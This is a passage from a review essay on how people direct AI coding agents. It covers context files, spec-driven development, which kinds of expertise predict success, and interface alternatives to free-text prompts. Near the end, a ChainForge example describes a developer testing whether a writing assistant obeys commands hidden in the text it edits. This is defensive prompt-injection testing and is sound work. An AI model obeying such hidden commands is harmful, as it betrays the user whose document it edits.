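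The experiment could have missed some benefits of context files. Developers use these files partly to make code follow a team's style, which tests rarely check. For the 138 tasks, a model had also rewritten each request as a detailed description with precise requirements, so a context file had less to add than it might in everyday work. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files and limiting handwritten ones to instructions the agent could not find elsewhere in the project, such as unusual conventions.

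By contrast, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla et al., 2026) found that context files reduced the agent's effort. The average task took 130 seconds with a context file and 163 without one, and the agent produced about 20 per cent less text with the file. The study did not measure whether the code was correct.

A later test used newer models but was much smaller. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's agent Codex with GPT-5.5 on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code succeeded in 53 per cent of attempts without a context file and 56 per cent with one. Codex succeeded in 59 per cent without one and 57 per cent with one. With so few tasks, the experiment had only a 57 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 30 percentage points. Khatri's analysis of the near misses is more informative. In one, the task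 called for renewing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri classes this as a poor design choice, which more facts about the project would not have prevented.

Khatri suggests that the earlier studies may disagree because one used Codex and the other used Claude, and different agents find different tasks hard. That cannot fully explain the disagreement over cost, because two of the four agents that Gloaguen and colleagues tested ran on Codex, and their costs also rose. The file's contents may matter more. One project's file warned that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished in about 34 minutes instead of 45. The comparison covers only five tasks, but it shows how one specific fact can save work that a general description would not.

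The arrangement of a configuration file seems to have little effect on whether a coding agent follows its instructions. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports 1,650 Claude Code sessions that varied the file's length, its organisation, the position of an instruction and the presence of conflicting instructions. None of these detectably affected compliance within the ranges tested. Compliance tended to fall as the agent wrote more code in a session, and it varied more with the task than with the file.

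### Specifications before code

Spec-driven development goes further and makes a written specification, instead of the conversation, the basis for the work. Two well-known tools for it are GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro. As *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes them, both take the developer through a series of documents before the agent writes any code. For the duplicate-payment check, the series might look like this:

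1. Requirements: "Flag an invoice if someone paid it in full twice within 30 days. Day 30 counts. Instalments do not."
2. Design: which payment records to read, how to match suppliers and where to show the list.
3. Tasks: write the matching rule, test it on invoice 1042, then add the list to the monthly report.
4. Code: the agent works through the tasks.

The developer is supposed to review each document before moving to the next. For about fifty years, software engineers have recommended writing specifications first, but these took a long time to write and went out of date. An agent can now draft one in minutes and work from ordinary language.

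Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, compared this procedure with what developers do. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools, and analysed Reddit discussions and 266 active public projects. Most practitioners used specifications mainly for large new features and skipped them for small fixes and emergencies. Most of the toolmakers said that a specification should state what to build and leave out how to build it, but an estimated 78 per cent of specification files in the public projects also described how. Such details may help the agent, but they go out of date whenever someone reorganises the code.

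Most interviewees found that agents worked more reliably from a specification, but they could not tell how much of the improvement came from better models. One team reported on Reddit that working from a specification used two to three times as much text as direct prompting and took about twice as long. After months of working this way, the team could not prove that the method had improved the code.

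Controlled evidence is scarce. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes 14 engineers trying Spec Kit over four months, but as an illustration, not an experiment. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) reports a controlled comparison on 32 features, but every version used specifications. The comparison tested adding automatic checks against the existing code, which raised quality, as judged by a language model, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

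### Discipline or unread text

Supporters argue that written specifications restore a discipline that vibe coding lacks. When someone closes a chat, the reasons behind the code are lost, but colleagues and later agents can read a specification. Writing one can also reveal decisions that the developer hasn't made yet. One toolmaker told Agarwal and colleagues that he reads the agent's draft asking himself, "is that what I want?"

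Critics say specification tools produce many documents that neither people nor agents follow closely. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) lists two reported weaknesses of Spec Kit: it generates a lot of text, and agents often ignore detailed instructions. The interviews support much of this criticism. Most interviewees who used the tools but had not built them read only parts of the specifications or had another agent review them. In the public projects, bots wrote 68.5 per cent of the comments on lines of specification files, although people may have discussed the files elsewhere.

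Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit of writing a specification may come mostly from working out the goal before handing over the task. If so, a short plan would provide much of the same benefit. To test this, they propose an experiment in which some developers write a specification and give it to the agent, others write one and withhold it, and a third group writes none. If the first two groups did equally well, writing the specification would matter more than giving it to the agent.

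Until someone runs that experiment, the strongest case is for a short specification in which a person reads the purpose, the main decisions and the acceptance criteria, which state what the finished program must do. Most of the practitioners who set or checked these criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, did not describe verification as a problem. This is only an association, but a plausible reason is that one misunderstanding can spread to the specification, the code and the tests if an agent writes all three. An agent that wrongly excludes day 30 would also exclude it in the test, so the program would pass.

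## Which kind of expertise predicts success: knowing the subject, knowing how to code, or knowing the tool?

In the duplicate-payment example, someone has to know that day 30 counts before an agent's plan, code or tests can treat it correctly, and that takes the accountant's domain expertise. But most people have some mixture of domain expertise, programming expertise and AI-use experience. A data scientist knows statistics, writes code and probably works with AI tools every day. If data scientists get better results from an agent than designers do, we can't tell from that comparison alone which kind of knowledge helped.

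Evidence from several 2026 studies suggests that knowledge of the particular task is the best predictor of success. Programming knowledge also helps, even when people never see the code, but how often someone uses AI tools predicts little. However, none of the studies measures all three kinds of expertise cleanly, and the largest comes from a company studying its own product.

### 400,000 sessions with a coding agent

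Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. The researchers included only sessions in which a person and the agent took turns, and left out automated runs and use through other companies' code editors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified each transcript, and the researchers saw only totals for groups of users. In 56 per cent of sessions, people were writing, fixing or testing code, or coordinating other agents. In the rest, they were running software, planning, exploring existing systems, analysing data or writing documents.

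The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions concern which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. For example, the accountant would decide that instalments do not count as duplicates, and the agent would choose the programming language.

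A typical session had about four prompts, and the agent took about ten actions after each one. It took about eight actions per prompt when people made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions.

The model also rated each person's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent more often than it corrected them. The rating applies to one task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. Anthropic's example of an expert, much like the accountant, has never used Python but tells the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the case the script gets wrong at the end of the month.

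The researchers could not ask users whether they had got what they wanted, so they used two measures of success. Judged success was the model's rating, based on the transcript, of whether the person had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. Verified success also required at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, code saved to the project's history or the user's explicit confirmation. The results leave out the 7.7 per cent of sessions that had no clear goal.

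| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after hitting trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit. The researchers adjusted the rates to compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, and to compare software workers only with each other. They based a session's value on what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace.

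A session counts as troubled if its transcript contains clear evidence of failure, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. Experts turned 15 per cent of their troubled sessions into verified successes, compared with 4 per cent for novices. The two groups may have been stuck on different problems, because experts' troubled sessions were worth about twice as much on average as novices'. If the experts' problems were harder, their recovery rate should have been lower, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain why they recovered more often.

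Occupation mattered less. The model inferred an occupation in about 70 per cent of sessions from clues such as file names and vocabulary, with instructions not to treat coding as a sign of a coding job. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for everyone else. For at least partial success, the figures were 89 and 88 per cent. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven percentage points of software workers, and managers did slightly better than software workers. Managers may be good at directing an agent, or they may just be more likely to confirm that it did what they asked, which counts as evidence of success.

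### What the expertise rating measures

Anthropic concludes that domain expertise, rather than coding proficiency, makes people effective with the tool. The study supports the claim about domain expertise better than the claim about coding, because it never measured coding proficiency separately. In a session about software, the domain is software, and the sample session that illustrates the expert level shows deep knowledge of the code and the technical environment, which most people would call programming expertise.

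Occupation is a poor substitute for that missing measure. A physicist or a financial analyst may have written code for years, and people outside software who choose to use a coding agent are probably more technical than most of their colleagues. The comparison of 34 with 29 per cent shows that job title matters little among people who already use Claude Code, but not how well an accountant who cannot read code would do.

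The signs of expertise and the signs of success also overlap somewhat. Suppose two users know the same amount and make the same request, but one adds "run the tests when you have finished". Asking for a check counts towards that user's expertise, and if the tests pass, that counts as hard evidence of success. Precise directions may have a similar effect, since they give the model something definite to judge the result against. Corrections could have the opposite effect, because correcting the agent makes a user look like an expert, but objecting to its output also counts as a sign of failure.

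Novices also do worse on the looser measure of success, which depends less on tests. They fail to reach even partial success in 23 per cent of sessions, compared with 8 or 9 per cent for people rated intermediate or higher, so requests for tests probably do not explain the whole gap. But the same model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a smooth session can make the user look more knowledgeable. Rating people on their first prompt alone, or testing their knowledge beforehand, would largely remove this problem.

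Experts and novices also bring different work. Each prompt set off about 12 actions in a typical expert session and five in a typical novice session, a difference of 140 per cent. After the researchers controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9 per cent more actions, which compounds to about 41 per cent over the four steps from novice to expert. The researchers used similar controls for the success rates, but these can remove only the differences that they thought of and could measure.

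Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that people in almost any occupation can use it well. It has published the wording of its classifiers and compared some of their results with automatic records. For instance, in more than 90 per cent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code, the records showed that code had changed. But these records can't confirm that a user was an expert or show whether anyone later used the code.

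### Twenty professionals and a missing label

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) avoided several of these problems by measuring expertise beforehand and giving everyone the same task and agent. They recruited 20 professionals at one large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering. Each had 30 minutes with GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

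The task came from the company's own hiring process, in which applicants had several days and no AI. Participants had to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave, using data on working habits such as hours spent in meetings, and submit it as a notebook, a document that combines code, results and explanation. Participants were told that the data did not record who had left and were asked to construct or simulate the missing label.

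When the researchers gave the agent the instructions in a single prompt, it made a circular error. To give an invented example, it might label everyone who works more than 50 hours a week and rarely meets their manager as having left, then train a model to predict who left from those same two variables. The model would reach an accuracy of 90 per cent or more by recovering the rule the agent made up, without learning anything about why people resign. The notebook would look finished, and the high score would make it look good.

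Ma and colleagues measured expertise with 28 questions about seven data-science skills. They split the participants at a natural gap in the scores into eight experts and 12 novices. Four of the five software engineers counted as novices and two of the five product managers as experts, so "expert" did not simply mean someone who can code. The measure mixes knowledge of data science with experience using AI, because a quarter of the questions asked how often people used AI for each skill.

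Two graders with data-science training scored each notebook for completeness (whether it contained what the instructions asked for) and validity (whether the analysis was sound). A language model proposed scores, and the graders corrected 15 of the 160. The researchers also checked whether participants understood what they had made, for instance how their label had been constructed.

| | Experts | Novices |
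|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole analysis and showed example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain which data their model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Built a model with the circular error | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Novices' notebooks were on average 14.6 percentage points more complete, but experts understood theirs better. No novice scored above 60 per cent for understanding. However, three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who handed the work to several agents and ran out of time before reading the result.

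Ma and colleagues give two counts of who noticed the circular error, which are consistent if no novice noticed it and two novices happened to avoid it. In their results, two experts and no novices noticed the error. In their discussion, 78 per cent of the novices and 67 per cent of the experts who built a model failed to notice it, which seems to mean that two of the nine novices did. Those percentages match the shares whose models contained the error, 7 of 9 novices and 4 of 6 experts, and all 11 of those people missed it. The other two novices built models without the error but showed no awareness of it when questioned.

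With so few people, small changes would reverse some of these comparisons. If one more expert had made the circular error, the experts' rate would have been 5 of 6, or 83 per cent, higher than the novices' 78 per cent. The difference in validity is also too small to mean much in this sample. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

The clearest result is a trade-off between finishing the task and understanding the work. The seven participants who understood their work best completed 30 per cent of it on average, compared with 76 per cent for the other 11 whose understanding could be scored. One designer pasted in the instructions, asked the agent whether the result met all the requirements, and ended with a complete notebook and an understanding score of zero. The designer said, "To complete the task well is a different question entirely." A data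 scientist who understood everything finished only an eighth of the task.

The four participants who both steered the agent's method and reviewed its output critically were all experts. People who led the work themselves understood more but finished less. This trade-off may be weaker when people have more than half an hour, because someone who understands an unfinished notebook can go on to complete it, while someone who doesn't understand a finished one must still learn how it works before defending or changing it.

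Participants who said beforehand that they trusted AI and were comfortable delegating to it were more confident in their results, with a correlation of 0.68. They also felt more engaged and more successful, but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. A designer with the lowest trust in the group completed 63 per cent of the task and gave the work the lowest possible confidence rating. Experts tended to trust AI more than novices did, so some of the extra confidence may have come from knowledge, but confidence still didn't reliably show whether the work was right.

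Novices also tended to overestimate how involved they would be. On a five-level scale, seven of the 12 had described a more active role for themselves than the researchers then observed, and none described a less active one. However, the question was about their usual work, and some people may delegate more when a task is unfamiliar.

### Programming knowledge when the code is hidden

In Ma and colleagues' task, participants could read the agent's code if they knew how. For *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) used a platform that hid the code. They asked 100 university students in Zurich to build small web applications on it by prompting Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. All the students had completed an introductory computer science course and had used language models for programming.

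The students explored a working sample application, such as a meal planner, and then had to describe it well enough for the agent to reproduce or extend it. They had no written description to paste into the prompt. The platform alerted them if they had overlooked a feature. A grader who did not know the students' other scores rated each feature of what they built.

Each student also took three tests. One tested computer science with questions in pseudocode, an informal notation not tied to any programming language. In another, students wrote an essay explaining a technical concept to an educated reader from outside the field. The third measured general reasoning, so the researchers could check whether the other two scores merely reflected it.

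Students' computer science scores correlated with their success at vibe coding at 0.39, and their writing scores at 0.29. Together, the two scores explained 21 per cent of the differences in success between students, with computer science adding about twice as much to the prediction as writing. When the researchers controlled for general reasoning, the correlation for computer science fell to 0.28 but was still statistically significant, while the correlation for writing fell to 0.19 and was no longer significant.

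The stronger students cannot have done better by reading the code, since nobody could see it. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science teaches people to break a problem into parts, or that it gives them useful vocabulary. Vocabulary is the less likely explanation, because replacing students' terms with the proper ones had little effect on the code in an experiment by Lucchetti and colleagues. Students who have learned to think about what a program stores and when that changes may instead notice more of what a prompt has to specify.

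Better writers seem to have succeeded more often partly because they wrote better prompts. An expert who didn't know the students' other results graded the quality of their prompts, and these grades correlated with success at 0.48. They also accounted for about half of the link between essay scores and success. Writing skill mattered no more for an application with deliberately meaningless labels than for one of the two ordinary applications, although the researchers had expected it to matter most there because the agent could not guess the application's purpose. All these results are correlations from a single session, so they cannot show that a course in writing or computer science would make someone better at vibe coding.

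These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's claim that a coding background matters little, but the students were all describing applications that somebody else had designed, so knowing a subject such as law or accounting gave them little advantage. Claude Code users mostly bring their own problems, where such knowledge can help more. For example, an accountant may know exactly what a payment check must do, even if they would have trouble describing a stranger's meal planner.

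*Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* also suggests that technical knowledge matters. It followed 36 graduate students, from computer scientists to business students, through a data analysis course with Google's Gemini built into the notebooks. Students with more technical experience did better when they had plenty of time. They wrote clearer prompts and used the AI to improve their plans, while novices mostly used it to fix immediate problems such as error messages. Self-rated communication skill did not predict success, but this does not necessarily conflict with the Zurich result, since people may be poor judges of their own writing.

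### Changing only the prompt

Studies of people can't easily separate what someone knows from how intelligent, careful or motivated they are. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* by not using human participants. They gave one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the same 40 proof tasks with four versions of the prompt, three of which imitated users with different kinds of knowledge.

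In each task, the agent had to convince a checking program that a claim was true by answering a series of questions. The claim might be that two networks of points and lines have different structures. For each question, the checker secretly picks one network, relabels its points and asks which network it picked. If the structures differ, a capable agent can always answer correctly, but if they are the same, it can only guess and will soon get one wrong.

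| Prompt | What it adds | Tasks solved, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 9 |
| Engineer | Practical advice, such as recording the checker's messages and leaving time to submit | 14 |
| Student | A general approach to this type of problem | 9 |
| Expert | How this particular problem was constructed, and a strategy for solving it | 22 |

For the network task, the student's prompt suggested looking for an invariant, a property that relabelling cannot change. The expert's prompt identified the part of the network to look for and the calculation to apply to it. With the student's prompts, the number of tasks on which the model's basic method was inadequate fell from 24 to 18, but the number on which it had broadly the right approach and still failed rose from seven to 13. General knowledge of the subject therefore improved the model's attempts without producing any more solutions.

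Chance probably doesn't explain the larger gains. In three runs on these tasks without extra guidance, the model solved 9.3 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.6. But the expert's prompt was an unusually large hint. The researchers had built each problem around a special structure that they normally hid from the agent, and a mathematician seeing the problem for the first time wouldn't know the structure either. The jump from 9 to 22 therefore exaggerates what mathematical expertise alone would add.

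The information in the expert's prompt is more like the accountant's knowledge of her own records. She knows from working with these payments that invoices 77 and 77-A are the same bill. She could not learn that from accounting principles, and an agent that has only the records might miss it. The experiment used just one model on artificial problems, but its result fits Lucchetti and colleagues' finding that students' prompts often began to work once the students added a missing fact.

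### Experience with AI tools

The engineer's prompts in the same experiment represent one kind of experience with AI. They gave only advice on how to get through a long task with an agent, with no mathematics, and they raised the number of solved tasks from 9 to 14. Knowing how to run an agent can therefore help, but studies of people find little or no benefit from familiarity with AI tools.

*Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* found that the Zurich students who used language models more often did worse at vibe coding, with a correlation of −0.26. They also wrote weaker essays, but did neither better nor worse in computer science. Thorgeirsson and colleagues speculate that relying on language models may weaken people's ability to express themselves, or that weaker writers may use the models more, but they cannot tell which from their data.

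Both studies relied on people's own reports of their use or familiarity, which may be a poor measure of skill. Someone can ask a chatbot for summaries every day without learning how to direct it or test it. The experiment on requirements training, which Ma also led, also suggests that skill is distinct from familiarity, because people new to prompting improved after practising a specific skill. In the data-analysis course, students' prompts improved after a live demonstration of AI use, but the researchers think that learning to evaluate the results probably takes guided practice and feedback.

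The Claude Code study provides little evidence about the effect of experience with the tool. An earlier Anthropic report tracked how often people automatically approve the agent's actions, but the Claude Code study did not control for how long someone had used the tool. Long-time users may give more precise directions and ask for more checks because they have learned what the agent needs. If so, the model would have rated them as subject experts, and some of the apparent benefit of subject expertise would come from practice with Claude Code.

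### Does AI narrow or widen the gap between people?

Researchers also disagree about whether AI helps less skilled or more skilled people most. Ma and colleagues cite evidence for both views. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) and Peng and colleagues (2023) found larger benefits for less experienced or lower-performing workers, while Daniotti and colleagues (2026) found larger productivity gains for experienced people. Becker and colleagues (2025) found that AI made experienced open-source developers about 20 per cent slower, although the developers believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. That experiment used tools from early 2025, so its results may not apply to current agents.

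Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up two questions: whether experts do better than novices when both have AI, and whether AI narrows the gap between them. Suppose that novices complete 10 of 100 tasks without AI and 50 with it, while experts complete 60 without it and 80 with it. Experts still do better with AI, but the gap has shrunk from 50 tasks to 30. To see whether AI narrows a gap, researchers need to know how large it was without AI. The Claude Code study, the 20-professional study and the Zurich study lack that comparison for their main tasks. They show that expertise goes with better results when everyone has AI, which would be true whether AI narrowed the gap or widened it.

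The answer also depends on how success is measured. In Ma and colleagues' study, novices did at least as well as experts at producing a finished notebook but were much worse at understanding it. An employer who looked only at the notebooks would think that AI had closed the gap, but would see that it hadn't after asking each person to explain and extend their work.

How long people had to work may explain some of the other conflicts. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* reports that time limits may remove the advantage of technical experience, which reappears when people have longer. The students first did exercises of about 15 minutes per task, then assignments set every two weeks. In 15 minutes, most people may get little further than the assistant's first attempt, which is much the same for everyone. With more time, those who can see what is wrong with that attempt can improve it.

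Expertise should also matter more when mistakes are hard to see. A novice can notice that a button in a meal planner does nothing and ask the agent to fix it, but a circular label inflates the score without producing an error message. Even experts missed some faults of this kind. In another part of the study by Ma and colleagues, none of the 20 participants who reviewed a flawed notebook without AI noticed that its text treated a correlation of −0.005 as meaningful.

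The source of the necessary knowledge may also matter. The instructions for the attrition task included the fact that the label was missing, and experts and novices differed least on this question. They differed much more on how their own models worked, which the instructions could not cover. AI should therefore narrow the gap between experts and novices most when the request already contains everything the agent needs, as it often does in exercises and tests. In ordinary work, some facts are not written down, and the user has to know which ones to mention.

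Finally, skilled people have less to gain from AI on work they already do quickly, and they may have to check what others produce. Ma and colleagues cite evidence from Xu and colleagues (2025) that AI-assisted programming adds maintenance and review work, especially for experienced developers. AI could then raise novices' output and lower experts' output. In a comparison of individual output, AI would appear to narrow the gap between them, even if novices produced more partly by taking up experts' time.

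No study has varied all these features together, so they remain possible explanations. A better test would have the same people do similar tasks with and without AI, under short and long time limits, and grade both the result and their understanding of it. Anthropic proposes to keep tracking whether expertise helps less as models improve, which would suggest that the models are beginning to supply judgment that users now provide. Over its seven months of data, success rates rose for both software workers and everyone else, and the gap between them stayed at five points.

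## When do forms, examples and clarifying questions work better than free text?

Even people who write well may leave facts out of a prompt if they don't know which ones the AI system needs. An interface can help by offering choices, showing how the system has interpreted the request, accepting examples or asking a question. These alternatives help most when users cannot easily describe what they want or have not noticed a choice they need to make. Free text is often enough for simple, one-off requests. The studies behind this pattern are small, and in them users' sense of control improved more than their results did.

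### How often a model guesses right

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured what happens when prompts omit requirements. They drew up 60 requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They took some from real prompts and produced others by using a language model to list possible failures or analyse faulty outputs. They kept only requirements that at least one of three human judges considered important. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task, rotated so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. A script or a language model then checked the outputs. On a sample, the language model agreed with people 95.6 per cent of the time.

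The main test used Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and o3-mini. Yang and colleagues counted a guess as reliable if at least 98 per cent of outputs met a requirement that the prompt had not mentioned.

| Kind of unstated requirement | Share guessed reliably |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| Format, such as opening with a summary | 70.7% |
| Conditional, such as warning about the weather | 22.9% |
| Taken from developers' existing prompts | 65.2% |

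The models were good at guessing widely shared preferences, which their makers had probably trained into them. Developers seem to spend many words asking for things that models would have done anyway. The models did much worse on requirements that apply only in particular circumstances. The accountant's rule about instalments, for example, matters only when someone has paid an invoice in parts. A model might lay out her list well without being asked and still get the instalments wrong.

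The guesses were also unstable. Success on an unstated requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as success on a stated one. When the researchers ran the same prompts on a newer version of a model, success fell by more than 20 per cent on 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for instance, was 48 per cent less likely than the May version to produce output that was easy to skim. Anyone who had relied on the old default would have had to notice the change and start asking for skimmable output.

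Stating every requirement also has limits, because models miss more of them when a prompt contains many. The models met 98.7 per cent of requirements when each prompt contained one. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0 per cent and Llama 3.3 met 79.7 per cent. Some requirements conflicted, but the models also missed some that had no obvious conflict, such as using analogies and examples. Yang and colleagues then used software to search for the requirements worth stating. On Llama 3.3, this improved performance by 3.8 per cent and shortened the prompts by more than 40 per cent.

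These figures are for models from 2024 and early 2025. The reasoning model o3-mini guessed about a fifth more requirements than Llama 3.3, so newer models may guess even more. But the experiment tested requirements that many users might share, and a model has less information to guess from when the missing fact is about one accountant's department.

### Controls made from a prompt

*Prompt Middleware* (2023) proposed a layer between the screen and the model that turns buttons and menus into prompts. A designer can build expert knowledge into this layer, so the user only has to choose an option. But an ordinary form covers only the questions its designer thought of. Newer systems try to avoid this limit by having a language model create controls for each request.

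*Dynamic Prompt Middleware* (2024) describes a system that gives users options for adjusting an answer. When a user asks for an explanation of a spreadsheet formula, for example, the system offers options for how detailed the explanation should be, what to focus on and what the user wants to learn. It preselects a choice for each, so the first answer appears without further work, and changing a choice produces a new answer. Users can also type a request for more controls, such as one for the format.

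Sixteen people, six of whom had never programmed, used both these generated controls and a fixed set to get explanations of code, long texts and new skills. They rated the generated controls as more effective on a seven-point scale (6.44 against 5.81) and felt less need for further control when using them (2.75 against 4.44). The generated controls did not make them more confident that they could answer questions about the material. They found the fixed controls more helpful on one of the six tasks, which involved a piece of Python code, but a difference on only one task may be due to chance.

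The study had no plain chat for comparison, so it can't show that either kind of control works better than free text. It was also too small to show whether non-programmers gained more than programmers. Some comments suggest that generated options help people who are new to a subject. One participant who knew little about the topic couldn't tell how the fixed options would help, and two others thought generated ones would be useful in unfamiliar fields. But generated options take more thought because they change with every request, and two participants preferred the fixed set when short of time. Microsoft's *Promptions helps make AI prompting more precise with dynamic UI controls* describes an open-source framework, based on this research, that lets developers add such controls to their own products.

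Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, instead turn phrases in the user's own prompt into controls. If someone asks for "a funny blog post in 3 paragraphs", "funny" can become a slider and "3 paragraphs" a counter. Changing the counter simply edits the prompt. The slider changes how the model chooses words. At each step, the model works out the probability *p* of every possible next word with and without "funny" in the prompt, and the slider's value, λ, scales the difference:

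log *p*(λ) = log *p*(without) + λ × [log *p*(with) − log *p*(without)]

At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, and at λ = 1 it has its normal effect. Suppose a word has a 1 per cent chance of coming next without "funny" and 2 per cent with it. The phrase doubles the word's chance, so λ = 2 doubles it twice, to 4 per cent, and λ = 3, the slider's maximum, raises it to 8 per cent. The system then rescales all the words' probabilities so that they add up to 100 per cent.

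Twelve people who used language models every day tried to reproduce target emails and explanations, once with these controls and once with an ordinary chat that used the same model. Each target had four preferences to match, such as a formal tone or a particular audience. Participants matched an average of 3.61 preferences with the controls and 3.31 with the chat. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the set-up favoured the controls because the researchers defined the targets by the kinds of preference that the controls adjust. Participants' sense of control differed more, averaging 6.25 with the controls and 4.08 with the chat on a seven-point scale.

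The controls seem most useful for adjustments of degree, such as how much to shorten a text. One participant who had asked the chat for a shorter text said, "I wanted 50%, but it compressed to 20%." Sliders accounted for 86 per cent of all adjustments, and 11 of the 12 participants preferred the controls for writing in which style matters. All 12 were experienced at prompting, and Zhang and colleagues did not analyse the effect of expertise, so the result may not hold for novices.

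### A restatement that the user can edit

A system can show the accountant how it interpreted "paid twice" by restating her request in its own terms, which a slider for tone would not do. In a technique called grounded abstraction matching, a model translates the user's request into code and runs it. A separate program translates the code back into a numbered list of steps in plain English. The user can correct a step and run the list again without seeing the code. Because the steps come from the code, they describe what the program did. A paraphrase of the request might only repeat the user's words without showing how the system interpreted them.

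For example, a journalist with a table of astronauts asks for their average mission length, but some cells in the new column are empty. The steps show that the program counted missions by looking for "STS", the label for Space Shuttle flights, which some astronauts' records don't contain. She changes the step to count the commas in each astronaut's list of missions and add one. The accountant could catch a wrong rule for matching invoices in the same way.

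Researchers tested this technique with 24 spreadsheet users and Codex, an early code-writing model. They randomly assigned half of the users to the editable steps and gave the other half general advice to describe the task in steps, specify the type of result and avoid terms that need background knowledge. All participants judged that they had completed all three tasks. People with the editable steps needed an average of 3.2, 3.5 and 4.5 attempts on the three tasks, compared with 2.3, 3.3 and 2.4 for people with the advice. These differences were not statistically significant, but the study found no evidence that the restatement saved work.

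The restatement did help people recognise answers that were partly right. In one task, participants had to find houses that met three criteria, and the code often checked only one or two. Across the three tasks, people with the editable steps moved on from a solved part to the next one 19 times, compared with seven times for people without them. Those without the steps were more likely to discard a useful start. Participants with little programming experience particularly valued the steps for finding mistakes. One participant noticed that the program had counted the Super Bowls held in New Orleans instead of those won by the city's team.

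This evidence for novices comes from their comments, since their results and ratings were no better. Current models would probably need fewer attempts than Codex did. A restatement can still reveal a wrong guess that causes no error message, but the user must know enough about the subject to recognise the mistake.

### Examples and side-by-side tests

People can often recognise a right answer without being able to state the rule behind it. In programming by example, the user gives the system sample inputs and the correct results, and the system infers a rule. The choice of examples matters more than their number. The accountant's request has eight possible interpretations, and each invoice she labels rules out those that would label it differently.

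| Invoice she labels | Her label | Readings left |
|---|---|---|
| Paid in full twice, three days apart, under one number | Duplicate | 8 |
| 310, paid in two halves | Not a duplicate | 4 |
| 77 and 77-A, from one supplier | Duplicate | 2 |
| 1042, paid again on day 30 | Duplicate | 1 |

The first example doesn't rule out any of the eight readings, because all of them would flag that invoice. Adding more examples like it wouldn't help. Each of the other three examples settles one question about what she means. She needs domain expertise to choose them, because she has to know which cases are borderline.

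Inexperienced users find this difficult. An online study of such users programming by example identified seven types of mistake in how they divide a program into parts and rule out unintended meanings. It concluded that programming-by-example tools need to give informative feedback on mistakes. For the accountant, a tool could search the records for invoices that the remaining readings would label differently and ask her to label those. She would then need to know only the right labels, not which invoices to look for.

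Examples can also show whether a prompt works reliably, since a prompt that succeeds once may fail the next time. *ChainForge* (Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) presents a visual tool for this kind of testing. The user connects boxes that hold prompts, inputs, models and scoring rules, and the tool runs every combination and plots the results.

In their example, a developer worries that an AI writing assistant might obey commands hidden in the text it is supposed to edit. She tests three editing instructions against several such attacks on four models, requesting three answers for each combination. Five attacks would produce 180 answers (3 × 5 × 4 × 3). A short script checks whether each attack succeeded, and within 15 minutes she can see which model resisted best. The accountant could test two wordings of her request on ten payments whose status she already knows, three times each,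 which would give her 60 answers to compare.

Arawjo and colleagues found that people without a computing background could use the tool to investigate their own questions. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't show how much their prompts improved. Participants given the same scenario and criteria ranked the criteria differently, so comparing outputs side by side does not settle which one is best. Many people who used the tool in their own work were building processes to handle data. Setting up a test makes more sense for a prompt that will run hundreds of times than for a single question.

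### When a question is worth asking

A system that notices a gap can ask the user about it. The question is worthwhile if the expected cost of guessing is higher than the cost of answering:

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of answering

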